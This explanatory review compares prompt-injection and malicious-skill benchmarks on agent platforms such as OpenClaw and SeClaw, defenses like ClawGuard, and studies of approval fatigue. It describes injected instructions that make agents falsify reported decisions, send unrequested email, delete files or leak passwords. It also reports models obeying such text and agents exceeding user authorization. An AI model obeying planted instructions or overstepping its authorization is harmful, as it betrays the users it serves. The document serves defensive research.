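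Each task runs in a fresh container with a working copy of the platform, including its real gateway and skill loader. The container holds an ordinary project folder whose configuration files contain fake passwords and keys. Each fake secret has a random ending, so it can't turn up by accident. A simulated user gives the agent a request, and a program then searches nine places for the secrets, including the agent's reply, its outgoing messages, its memory and the gateway's log. The program follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model as a judge. SafeClawArena also includes a simulated Google Workspace, so agents can send emails and upload files without contacting real services.

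The tasks fall into four groups. In 100 of them, the attacker has published a malicious skill, which may contain harmful instructions, a plugin or a script. Another 60 concern the agent's persistent state (its memory and configuration). In some of these, the researchers restart the gateway between two conversations to see whether planted text survives and changes the agent's later behavior. The largest group, with 146 tasks, tests whether secrets leak into places such as emails, shared documents and logs. The last 100 tasks test indirect prompt injection.

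Some of the data-leak tasks have no attacker, so the overall averages are not injection rates. In one such type of task, the user asks the agent to review a project's settings, and the agent fails the test if it prints the passwords.

In the injection group, an honest user asks the agent to read a document that contains planted text. There are five types of attack, with 20 tasks each:

- reversing a decision that the agent reports, such as a rejected paper
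- sending a reply that the user only wanted drafted
- deleting a different file from the one the user named
- treating a healthy software deployment as a failed one
- putting passwords into an outgoing message

An attack succeeds if the agent's action or report matches the attacker's goal instead of the user's request. This criterion mostly measures whether the model follows the planted text. In the first type of attack, the harm is a false statement in the agent's reply, which a sandbox or network filter would not stop.

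### SeClaw's defenses

SeClaw comes from the research group SaFo Lab, and the benchmark used version 0.1.0. Niu and colleagues listed 11 defenses a platform could have and found eight of them in SeClaw, all partially implemented.

Three of the eight deal with skills. A content audit scans a skill's code and text for dangerous patterns before the agent uses it. A privilege audit confines the skill to the workspace and prohibits certain commands, and the gateway checks these limits before each operation. An optional Docker sandbox isolates what the skill runs.

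Two others target indirect injection. Input sanitization uses a guard model, a separate model that screens incoming content for planted instructions. Action authorization should ensure that every action traces back to the user's request, so that instructions in a document are treated only as data. SeClaw implements action authorization with rules on which steps the agent may take and where information may go.

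The remaining three protect stored and outgoing data. SeClaw audits the agent's memory and keeps snapshots that it can restore. It also gives each messaging channel its own context and checks the agent's output for secrets.

Like the other two platforms, SeClaw lacks cryptographic signing for skills, a lock on the configuration file, and a credential vault. A vault would show the model a placeholder and insert the real password only when an authorized tool needed it.

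SeClaw also leaves out some of OpenClaw's features. It doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, and its configuration file has fewer settings. Both omissions greatly affect its results.

### Average results on three platforms

The researchers tested OpenClaw 2026.3.12 and a NemoClaw release they list as 2026.3.11. The table averages attack success over the five models: GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

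| Attack group | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Persistent state | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Data leaks | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Indirect injection | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| **All tasks** | **406** | **53.5%** | **51.7%** | **34.9%** |

NemoClaw did only slightly better than OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute this to NemoClaw's coarse sandboxing, which runs the gateway and the tools as separate users but doesn't check individual operations. The benchmark's design probably also contributed. NemoClaw's main addition is a filter on outgoing network traffic, and the filter had little to block because the Google services were simulated. The benchmark also counts a secret in the agent's reply or log as a leak, even if it never leaves the container.

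SeClaw beats OpenClaw by 43 points on malicious skills but by only 9 on indirect injection. The overall figures therefore greatly overstate SeClaw's advantage for users who worry mainly about hostile web pages and emails.

### Indirect injection by model

The average for indirect injection combines large improvements on two models with increases on the other three.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw | Change from OpenClaw to SeClaw | 95% interval for the change |
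|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% | −33 points | −46 to −20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% | −35 points | −48 to −22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% | +6 points | −7 to +19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% | +13 points | 0 to +26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% | +6 points | −5 to +17 |

The intervals are a calculation from the published rates and show how much of each change could be chance. Each rate comes from 100 tasks. If the two rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard error of their difference is

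√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/100 + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/100]

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *p₁* is 0.58 and *p₂* is 0.71, so the standard error is about 6.7 points and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 26. As a rule of thumb, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Both GPT improvements easily pass this test, but the increases for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 do not. The safest reading is that SeClaw made no clear difference to either of the latter two models.

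SeClaw probably made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to these attacks. The model's attack success rate was 13 points higher on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the rate on SeClaw was also 22 points higher than the 49% on NemoClaw, which behaves much like OpenClaw in this benchmark, and the interval for that difference is about 9 to 35 points.

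The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals show, because they treat the 100 tasks as independent when they are five sets of 20 similar tasks. However, every platform ran the same tasks, so comparing the results task by task could detect smaller differences between platforms.

The 8.6-point average improvement, measured across 500 runs per platform, is larger than chance would usually produce for these particular models, but it depends on the two GPT models. The other three got worse by an average of about 8 points, so a benchmark with one GPT model and four others could easily have found no benefit.

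Claude Opus 4.6 resisted injection on OpenClaw better than the other models by more than 40 points, a difference well beyond chance. In one test, a backup skill included a false statement that an earlier security check had approved displaying passwords. Claude refused and warned the user, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash complied.

Claude resisted some kinds of attack, but on NemoClaw it ran harmful scripts bundled with skills in 16 of 20 tasks, compared with 8 of 20 for GPT-5.4. The user had asked the agent to run these scripts, whose documentation looked legitimate. Niu and colleagues suggest that following instructions well becomes a weakness when the user unknowingly asks for something harmful.

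### What each defense appears to contribute

Niu and colleagues also compared SeClaw with OpenClaw on the attacks that each defense should stop.

| Defense | Attacks it targets | Tasks | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content audit | Malicious plugins and scripts | 40 | 66 points |
| Skill privilege audit | Malicious instructions in skills | 60 | 28 points |
| Context isolation | Secrets carried from one task or agent to another | 22 | 14 points |
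| Output leakage detection | All data leaks | 146 | 12 points |
| Action authorization | All indirect injections | 100 | 9 points |
| Input sanitization | Three of the five injection types | 60 | 6 points |
| Memory integrity | Planted text or secrets in memory | 50 | 1 point |

The table has no figure for the optional sandbox. The last two decreases are small enough to be due to chance, and the one for context isolation is based on only 22 tasks.

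#### Most of the 66 points come from a missing feature

The content audit targets 20 tasks with malicious plugins and 20 with malicious scripts. On OpenClaw, the plugin attacks succeeded every time with every model because plugins bypass the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load these plugins.

A fall from 100% to 0% on half of the 40 tasks lowers the average by 50 points. The other 16 of the 66 points correspond to a fall of about 32 points on the script attacks. The missing plugin loader therefore explains about three-quarters of the 66-point drop listed for the content audit.

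The loss of plugins is a real drawback for SeClaw users who rely on a skill with its own plugin, for example to connect to an unusual messaging service. OpenClaw could get the same protection by removing the same feature, but many of its users would object. The smaller configuration file also gives legitimate users fewer options, but it made six of the ten configuration attacks impossible because the settings they change don't exist.

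Removing the 20 plugin tasks from the totals gives a better idea of what SeClaw's other differences achieve.

| Model | OpenClaw, all tasks | SeClaw, all tasks | OpenClaw, without plugin tasks | SeClaw, without plugin tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 29.6% | 65.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% | 68.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
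| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% | 17.9% | 22.0% |

The GPT models keep nearly all of their improvement, but Gemini 3 Flash loses almost all of its improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 do slightly worse on SeClaw, though these differences could be due to chance.

#### Why the figures do not isolate single defenses

SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many ways, and the researchers did not switch its defenses on and off individually, so the 12-point fall in data leaks, for example, reflects all the differences combined. Two differences outside SeClaw's listed defenses could also affect the results. SeClaw clears the context between tasks, and the researchers communicated with it through a command line but used a web interface for the other platforms.

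The figures also overlap, so adding them would count some improvements twice. Input sanitization and action authorization both target indirect injection, and all 60 tasks counted in the first row are among the 100 counted in the second.

With SeClaw, attack success fell by 8.6 points over all 100 injection tasks but by only 6 points on the 60 that its input filter should catch. On the other 40, the fall must therefore have been about 12 points. SeClaw improved more on the attacks that its filter was not expected to recognize, which suggests that something other than the filter produced much of the benefit.

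A proper test would start with the complete SeClaw, disable one defense at a time and repeat the same tasks with several models. Niu and colleagues leave this to future work. Until then, the small falls in the table are more informative than the large ones, which could have several causes. Attack success fell by only 1 point for memory integrity, so SeClaw's memory audit and snapshots, together with its other defenses, did almost nothing against the attacks they should have stopped.

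### Leaks that moved into tool calls

Some secrets stopped leaking in one place but leaked in another. On OpenClaw, the model writes notifications as ordinary prose and decides whether to include or mask a password. SeClaw provides a structured tool, `notification_send`, with a field for the message body. Niu and colleagues found that models put the password in this field because the tool's format called for content.

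SeClaw removes free-form prose, which can help or harm depending on how the model handles secrets. According to SafeClawArena, GPT-5.4 improved because it had been leaking secrets in that prose, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been masking secrets in prose but filled in the real values when a tool required them.

This explanation fits password leaks better than indirect injection. In four of the five injection types, the attacker wants something other than a password, such as a false decision or a deleted file. A required message field doesn't explain why a model would report that a rejected paper had been accepted. The increase in successful injections against Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore remains largely unexplained.

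SeClaw's execution log caused a similar problem. The log, intended to help investigators, records the agent's tool calls in detail, including any secrets the model puts into them. A later request to summarize recent activity can bring those secrets back into the conversation. On a security scale where 1 means that nothing leaked, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on SeClaw in these tasks, lower than on the other two platforms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on SeClaw because it kept secrets out of its tool calls.

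The benchmark's two measures of data leaks sometimes give conflicting results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of successful data-leak attacks rose from 8.2% on OpenClaw to 17.1% on SeClaw, yet the average security score improved from 0.67 to 0.94. The score gives more weight to damaging secrets, such as database passwords, and allows partial credit. SeClaw could therefore have allowed more successful leaks while reducing the total damage. The success rate matters more to users who can't tolerate losing even a minor key.

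### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Three other studies from 2026 test different parts of the question. All find that both the model and the framework matter, but their results differ on how much.

#### Six variants of OpenClaw

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five products based on it. Overall attack success ranged from 16.0% on MaxClaw to 54.9% on QClaw. Most of these products ran on different models, so the range doesn't separate the framework's effect from the model's.

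Two of the study's comparisons change either the model or the framework, but not both. On OpenClaw, 40 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi K2.5, a difference of about 5 percentage points that could be chance. With Kimi K2.5 on KimiClaw, a Moonshot AI service that connects a web interface to OpenClaw, 84 attacks succeeded, so changing the framework raised the success rate by about 17 points. The increase was greatest for attacks that spread to other computers on the network, where successes rose from 1 of 12 to 8 of 12.

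KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. The filter may have helped in some categories, since none of the 15 attempts to send data out succeeded, compared with three on OpenClaw. But a list of forbidden terms does little against requests that look like routine system administration, such as listing network connections.

Most of the tests are harmful requests sent directly to the agent, so the results measure how readily it refuses its own user and provide little evidence about indirect injection. An agent that refuses these requests could still obey instructions hidden in a web page.

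#### LivePI and the group-chat problem

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw in more realistic conditions, with live email and chat accounts, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Its 169 attacks placed instructions in group chats, emails, local files, web posts and code repositories, with goals such as stealing files or transferring money.

Overall attack success ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with every model, even when the attacker's account had never paired with the agent. Zhao and colleagues traced this at least partly to OpenClaw giving group members' messages the same label as the user's, whereas it passed web pages and files to the model as tool results.

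Separating the group-chat attacks from the others shows how much this one problem contributes.

| Model | Successful group-chat attacks (of 15) | Other successful attacks (of 154) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 31 |
| GLM-5 | 15 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 35 |

Most of the attacks that worked against Claude came through group chats, so changing how OpenClaw labels group messages might prevent more of them than any further improvement to the model. The same change would not prevent most of the attacks that worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

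LivePI's ranking of models partly matches SafeClawArena's, with Claude Opus 4.6 the most resistant to injection in both, but its attack success rates are much lower. Excluding group chats, LivePI attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Claude and 23% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 58% for indirect injection on OpenClaw in SafeClawArena. LivePI attacks had to cause conspicuous harm, such as turning off a firewall, while many SafeClawArena attacks need only a small change to the task, which is less suspicious.

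Zhao and colleagues also built a defense that filters text before the model reads it and checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested it on, no attack reached its goal. They had added seven rules specifically for the resources these attacks target, such as the wallet. SafeClawArena's models differed in how they responded to SeClaw, so this defense might also work better or worse with another model.

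#### AutoRedClaw and the opposite result for Gemini

The newest study, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), contradicts SafeClawArena most directly. It used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write attacks and the files and web pages needed to run them. The resulting benchmark, RedClaw-Bench, has 330 cases. In 150 of these, outside content is designed to make the agent save malicious instructions or install a malicious skill. Another 150 start with the malicious material already in place and test whether the agent acts on it later. The last 30 are ordinary indirect injections.

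Attacks succeeded far less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. Averaged over four models, attempts to plant material succeeded 13.0% of the time on SeClaw and 65.7% on OpenClaw. When the material was already in place, the rates were 10.5% on SeClaw and 69.2% on OpenClaw. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also appear in SafeClawArena, whose persistent-state group is the closest match to these tests.

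| Test | GPT-5.4, OpenClaw to SeClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw to SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| SafeClawArena, persistent state | 76.7% to 30.0% | 53.3% to 61.7% |
| RedClaw-Bench, planting malicious material | 64.7% to 9.3% | 54.7% to 16.7% |
| RedClaw-Bench, material already in place | 44.7% to 6.7% | 72.0% to 13.3% |

Both benchmarks show a large benefit for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, SafeClawArena shows no benefit and RedClaw-Bench a very large one.

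Case selection could explain part of the conflict. The benchmark includes only attacks that had succeeded in a trial run on OpenClaw, so it excludes any that work on SeClaw but not on OpenClaw, such as attacks that exploit SeClaw's structured tools. This favors every framework except OpenClaw. It probably can't explain the whole difference, because Nanobot had the same advantage and its average rates were about as high as OpenClaw's.

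SeClaw also completed fewer of the users' legitimate tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never reached them. SaFo Lab, which makes SeClaw, also hosts AutoRedClaw's code. That connection is a good reason to replicate the results independently, though it doesn't make them wrong.

RedClaw-Bench also shows how much results can vary between runs. Every case had succeeded in an earlier trial with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenClaw, but when the researchers retested that combination, only 81.3% of the planting attacks and 90.7% of the others succeeded. So a difference of a few percentage points between two platforms means little.

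#### The shares due to model and framework

The published tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in attack success comes from the model, the framework and the particular combination of the two. The calculation adds up the squared differences between each combination's success rate and the overall average, then divides the total among these three sources. The combination's share also includes chance variation.

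| Results | Model | Framework | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeClawArena, all tasks | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| SafeClawArena, indirect injection | 67% | 3% | 29% |
| RedClaw-Bench, planting malicious material | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| RedClaw-Bench, material already in place | 15% | 79% | 6% |

The RedClaw-Bench rows cover the four frameworks that the researchers tested with all four models: OpenClaw, Nanobot, SeClaw and ZeroClaw, another security-focused agent. (Rounding keeps one row from adding up to 100%.)

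The two benchmarks produce almost opposite results, partly because they compare different products. SafeClawArena includes one model that is much more resistant than the others, and two of its three platforms behave almost identically. RedClaw-Bench has two permissive frameworks and two restrictive ones. These shares describe the products tested, and adding one very strong model or one very strict framework could change them substantially.

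How well a framework can protect against an attack also depends on the type of attack. A framework can protect its own memory and configuration files with fixed rules, but it has no simple rule for deciding whether a sentence in a document should affect a summary. This may be why the framework accounts for so little of the variation in SafeClawArena's injection tasks. RedClaw-Bench can't be used to check that figure, because Li and colleagues ran their 30 ordinary injections only on two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. They succeeded 23.3% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

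### What the results mean for newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in SafeClawArena, and OpenClaw has changed since the March 2026 version that was tested, for instance by adding per-session permission modes. Even RedClaw-Bench, from October 2026, used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of these studies tests the models that users would choose in late 2026.

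Newer models are not necessarily safer: on OpenClaw, about as many indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.4 as against the older GPT-5.1-Codex. Models with low attack success rates on older tests can also be vulnerable. No more than 1% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but when each model was run on OpenClaw, more than 60% of RedClaw-Bench's attempts to plant malicious material succeeded.

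If new models resist planted text at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, a framework like SeClaw can do little to lower the injection rate further, and it could raise the rate by adding new places for secrets to leak. A better model would not reduce the success of malicious plugins on a framework that loads them without checking them.

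## What stricter controls cost in completed tasks and user approvals

Attack success rates don't measure what users give up for protection. Agents complete about a tenth fewer tasks with LlamaFirewall's detectors. SeClaw cannot load bundled plugins, skill scanners flag many harmless skills, and allowlists hinder open-ended web research.

Runtime layers added to an existing agent are a good way to measure how stricter controls affect completed tasks and user approvals, because researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the layer. ClawGuard, a layer for OpenClaw, has the most complete published measurements.

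### How ClawGuard decides on a tool call

ClawGuard limits what an agent can do after it has followed an injected instruction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, describe how it sets rules for each task:

1. Before the agent calls any tool, the model reads the user's request and proposes which websites, folders and commands the task needs. No outside content has arrived yet, so a malicious page cannot influence the proposal.
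2. The user reviews the proposed rules and can edit them.
3. ClawGuard adds fixed rules that the task's rules cannot override. These block access to stored credentials, for example, and changes to the agent's own configuration.

ClawGuard then checks the command, file paths and network destinations in every tool call. It blocks the call if any part matches a deny rule, and lets it run if every part matches an allow rule. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve the call and blocks it if no answer arrives in time.

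In the example of the web page with a hidden passage, the rules would allow the agent to fetch the page. The rules probably wouldn't cover the user's notes, since a summary doesn't require them, so she would get a prompt when the agent tried to open them. ClawGuard's protection would depend on her answer.

### ClawGuard's attack results and utility

Zhao and colleagues ran six sets of attacks on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the attack success rates averaged over the five models.

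| Attack set | Where the attack is | OpenClaw alone | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Outside content | 1.4% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Outside content | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| ChatInject | Outside content | 3.1% | 0% |
| SkillInject | Skill files | 34.3% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox | Tools connected through MCP | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tools connected through MCP | 23.4% | 5.4% |

ClawGuard had little to prevent in the first three sets because these models already resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks in outside content. It made a large difference against malicious skills and tools. The attacks that still worked often changed the agent's output without needing a suspicious tool call. For example, one document-editing skill told the agent to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate".

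To measure how ClawGuard affects task completion, the researchers gave the agents separate, harmless tasks. The utility columns show the completion rate with ClawGuard as a share of plain OpenClaw's rate. The first column covers runs where every request for approval is refused. The second covers runs where up to three requests per task are granted, and a task that needs more counts as failed.

| Harmless tasks | Utility kept, no approvals | Utility kept, up to three approvals | Extra tokens |
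|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system (AgentBench-OS) | 88.8% | 94.9% | 3.1% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 78.5% | 91.7% | 6.2% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Lite) | 94.9% | 98.8% | 5.6% |
| **Average** | **87.4%** | **95.1%** | **5.0%** |

These percentages are relative to the agent's performance before the stricter controls. An agent that had completed 52% of the web tasks and kept 78.5% of that utility would complete about 41%. Utility drops most on web tasks because they involve many different pages, so more actions need approval.

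Every approval request was denied in the attack tests, so their results apply only to the setting that produced the 87.4% figure. Nobody has measured attack success in the setting that keeps 95.1% of utility. Attack success could be higher there because users might approve injected actions as well as legitimate ones.

The loss of utility also depends on which model writes the rules. Without user approvals, utility fell by 8.1% when GPT-5.4 wrote them and by 21.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules.

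#### Costs the study did not measure

The token figures cover only tasks that the agents completed, so they omit tokens spent on failures. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully measure three practical costs:

- **Latency.** ClawGuard adds a planning step and a check at every call, and any approval adds the time the user takes to answer.
- **Approval burden.** The cap of three shows that most tasks can finish with few approvals. It does not show how many prompts a user would see in a week, or how carefully she would read the last one.
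- **Long workflows.** A project that runs over several sessions may need websites and files that nobody could have predicted from the first request. The study did not test how well an agent recovers when its rules no longer fit the work.

### ClawKeeper and benchmarks built by a defense's own developers

ClawKeeper adds three protections to OpenClaw: a skill with written safety rules, a plugin that checks settings and monitors activity, and a "Watcher". The Watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that follows the first one's work and can make it pause for the user's approval. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the package with seven other security add-ons, using GLM-5 as the model.

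The researchers wrote 140 adversarial instances, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people judged whether the defense had worked in each run. The table compares ClawKeeper with the best other add-on in each category.

| Category | Best other add-on | ClawKeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 65% (ClawSec) | 90% |
| Leaks of credentials and private data | 70% (OSPG) | 85% |
| Privilege escalation | 60% (ClawBands) | 85% |
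| Dangerous commands | 45% (ClawBands) | 90% |
| Changes to configuration files | 65% (SecureClaw) | 90% |
| Detection of vulnerable settings | 65% (ClawBands) | 85% |
| Malicious skills | 60% (Clawscan-Skills) | 90% |

Each instance accounts for five percentage points, so ClawKeeper's lead on leaks is a difference of three instances. The comparison also has no results for OpenClaw without an add-on. GLM-5 may have refused some of the attacks by itself, and the table doesn't distinguish those refusals from attacks the add-ons blocked.

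A benchmark written by a defense's own developers can show that the defense works against the threats they anticipated. It can also reveal gaps in coverage. None of the other add-ons supported more than three of the seven categories. Such a benchmark is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the same people chose both the threats and the protections. Liu and colleagues partly reduced this problem by drawing their categories from a public security project and from other defenses. ClawGuard's researchers went further by using other groups' attack sets.

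All 140 instances contain an attack. The reviewers counted a defense as successful only if it left legitimate functions intact, but the comparison includes no separate set of harmless tasks. It therefore doesn't measure how often defenses raise false alarms or pause unnecessarily during ordinary work, so an add-on that constantly interrupted the user could still score well.

Liu and colleagues say that running the Watcher on the user's computer also takes roughly as much computing power as a second OpenClaw agent. Hosting it on a remote server avoids that load but sends the contents of the user's sessions to the server.

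### AgentDojo's tool filter

The idea of restricting an agent to what its task requires predates ClawGuard. The 2024 AgentDojo paper tested a simple version called a tool filter. Before seeing any outside content, the model selects the tools it expects to need for the user's request, and the agent can then use only those tools.

With GPT-4o, the tool filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from more than half to less than a tenth, while the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. The attacks were not adapted to the filter, but rewording an injection cannot restore a tool that the filter has removed. An attacker who adapts would have to find a goal that the agent can achieve with its remaining tools.

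The filter does not work for tasks whose tools are unknown in advance. An agent working through a to-do list, for example, has to read the list before it can tell whether it needs the calendar, the browser or the payment tool. If it chose its tools again after reading the list, any injected item could influence the choice.

The filter also gives no protection when the legitimate task and the attack need the same tool. For example, an agent that has to send one email can send another to the attacker. ClawGuard's rules are more precise because they also cover files and network destinations. When a task needs something unexpected, ClawGuard can ask the user instead of failing.

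### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without careful review after seeing many of them. The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, since most of the commands users approve are probably harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

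Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and may have been less careful than with their own files. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

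"Always allow" buttons can turn a tired user's approval into a permanent one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and to make clear whether an action can be undone.

### Asking about every action or only risky ones

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common approach, in which the framework sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether the user could reverse them. It then blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and asks the user about the rest. Sorting errors either cause unnecessary prompts or let dangerous actions run without approval.

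A language model can separate harmless actions from dangerous ones, as in OpenClaw's `auto` mode. Anthropic tested its own version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorized. In the missed cases, the model usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

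*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of asking users for permission, with 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. The task required 11 of these actions, while the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it.

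One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model selects | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
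| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the second group for a decision, but the participants approved 46% of them. Fatigue probably doesn't fully explain these approvals, since the session lasted about 11 minutes. Many of the actions looked helpful, and most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport.

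Rules set in advance did not help much because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The third group's result is somewhat less certain because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. The study also tested an agent that overstepped on its own, without a prompt injection. An injected action might look more suspicious, or an attacker might make it look equally helpful.

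### Permissions for each skill

SkillGuard's manifests can reduce approval prompts because they mark each permission in advance as allowed, denied or requiring confirmation. They can also limit a permission, for example to a single folder. These limits still apply when a user approves an action for the whole session, so the user does not accidentally approve it everywhere.

Pan and colleagues found that agents completed 108 of 124 legitimate tasks (87.1%) without SkillGuard and 100 (80.6%) with it. The entire drop occurred on Codex CLI, where completed tasks fell from 40 of 41 to 32. SkillGuard can block legitimate steps when a manifest lacks the permissions they need. These tasks ran with an injection present, so the results do not measure SkillGuard's effect on tasks without one.

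SkillGuard nearly doubled the average running time on Codex CLI, from 190 to 365 seconds, because the agent often made a new plan after SkillGuard blocked an action. On Claude Code, the average fell from 338 to 193 seconds because the agent tended to stop when blocked.

The tests automatically approved every request that a skill's manifest declared. Pan and colleagues argue that real users would refuse some suspicious requests and be better protected than the results show. However, the approval rates in the other studies suggest that the improvement could be small. Users might also refuse legitimate requests, which would lower the number of completed tasks.

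Some attacks need no extra permission. In one test, a malicious email skill told the agent to forward the whole inbox to another address, and the skill's manifest already allowed it to send email. Asking the user to approve each message would at least give her a chance to stop this, unlike a permission she had already granted to the whole skill.

### Booking travel from an inbox

Suppose a user asks her agent to find a conference invitation in her inbox, book a flight and email the itinerary to a colleague. Another message in the inbox contains injected instructions. She could run the agent in one of three ways:

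- **Open access** gives it every tool and never asks for approval.
- **Task-limited tools** leave it able to read email, search for flights, book them and send email.
- **Approval for outgoing actions** keeps every tool available but asks before the agent contacts an outside service, including a flight search. Reading her inbox needs no approval.

The table assumes that the model obeys every injected instruction.

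| Action | Open access | Task-limited tools | Approval for outgoing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected: delete her files with a shell command | Runs | Stopped | Runs |
| Injected: forward a password-reset email to the attacker | Runs | Runs | Stopped if she refuses |
| Injected: book the ticket in a stranger's name | Runs | Runs | Stopped if she notices the name |
| Injected: tell her the wrong departure time | Runs | Runs | Runs |
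| Legitimate: search for flights six times | Runs | Runs | Six prompts |
| Legitimate: book the flight | Runs | Runs | One prompt |
| Legitimate: email the itinerary | Runs | Runs | One prompt |
| Legitimate: open a hotel list linked in the invitation | Runs | Blocked | One prompt |

Task-limited tools stop the file deletion without any effort from the user, but they also block the hotel list, because nobody knew about the link when the task began. Requiring approval for outgoing actions doesn't stop the deletion, which happens on her own computer, and it prompts her nine times for legitimate work. Seven of those prompts are for searches and a web page, and they could easily get her used to clicking "approve" before the booking appears.

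It is hard to predict how often the user would refuse the forwarded email. Anthropic's testers refused about one dangerous command in seven, while participants in Yan's study refused about 60% of unrequested actions when they reviewed every step.

Combining the two restrictions would work better. The agent would have only the four tools and would ask before booking a flight or emailing anyone other than the colleague named in the request. The legitimate work would need one approval prompt, for the booking, and the attempt to forward the password-reset email would trigger a second. She would still have to open the hotel list herself and could still get the wrong departure time.
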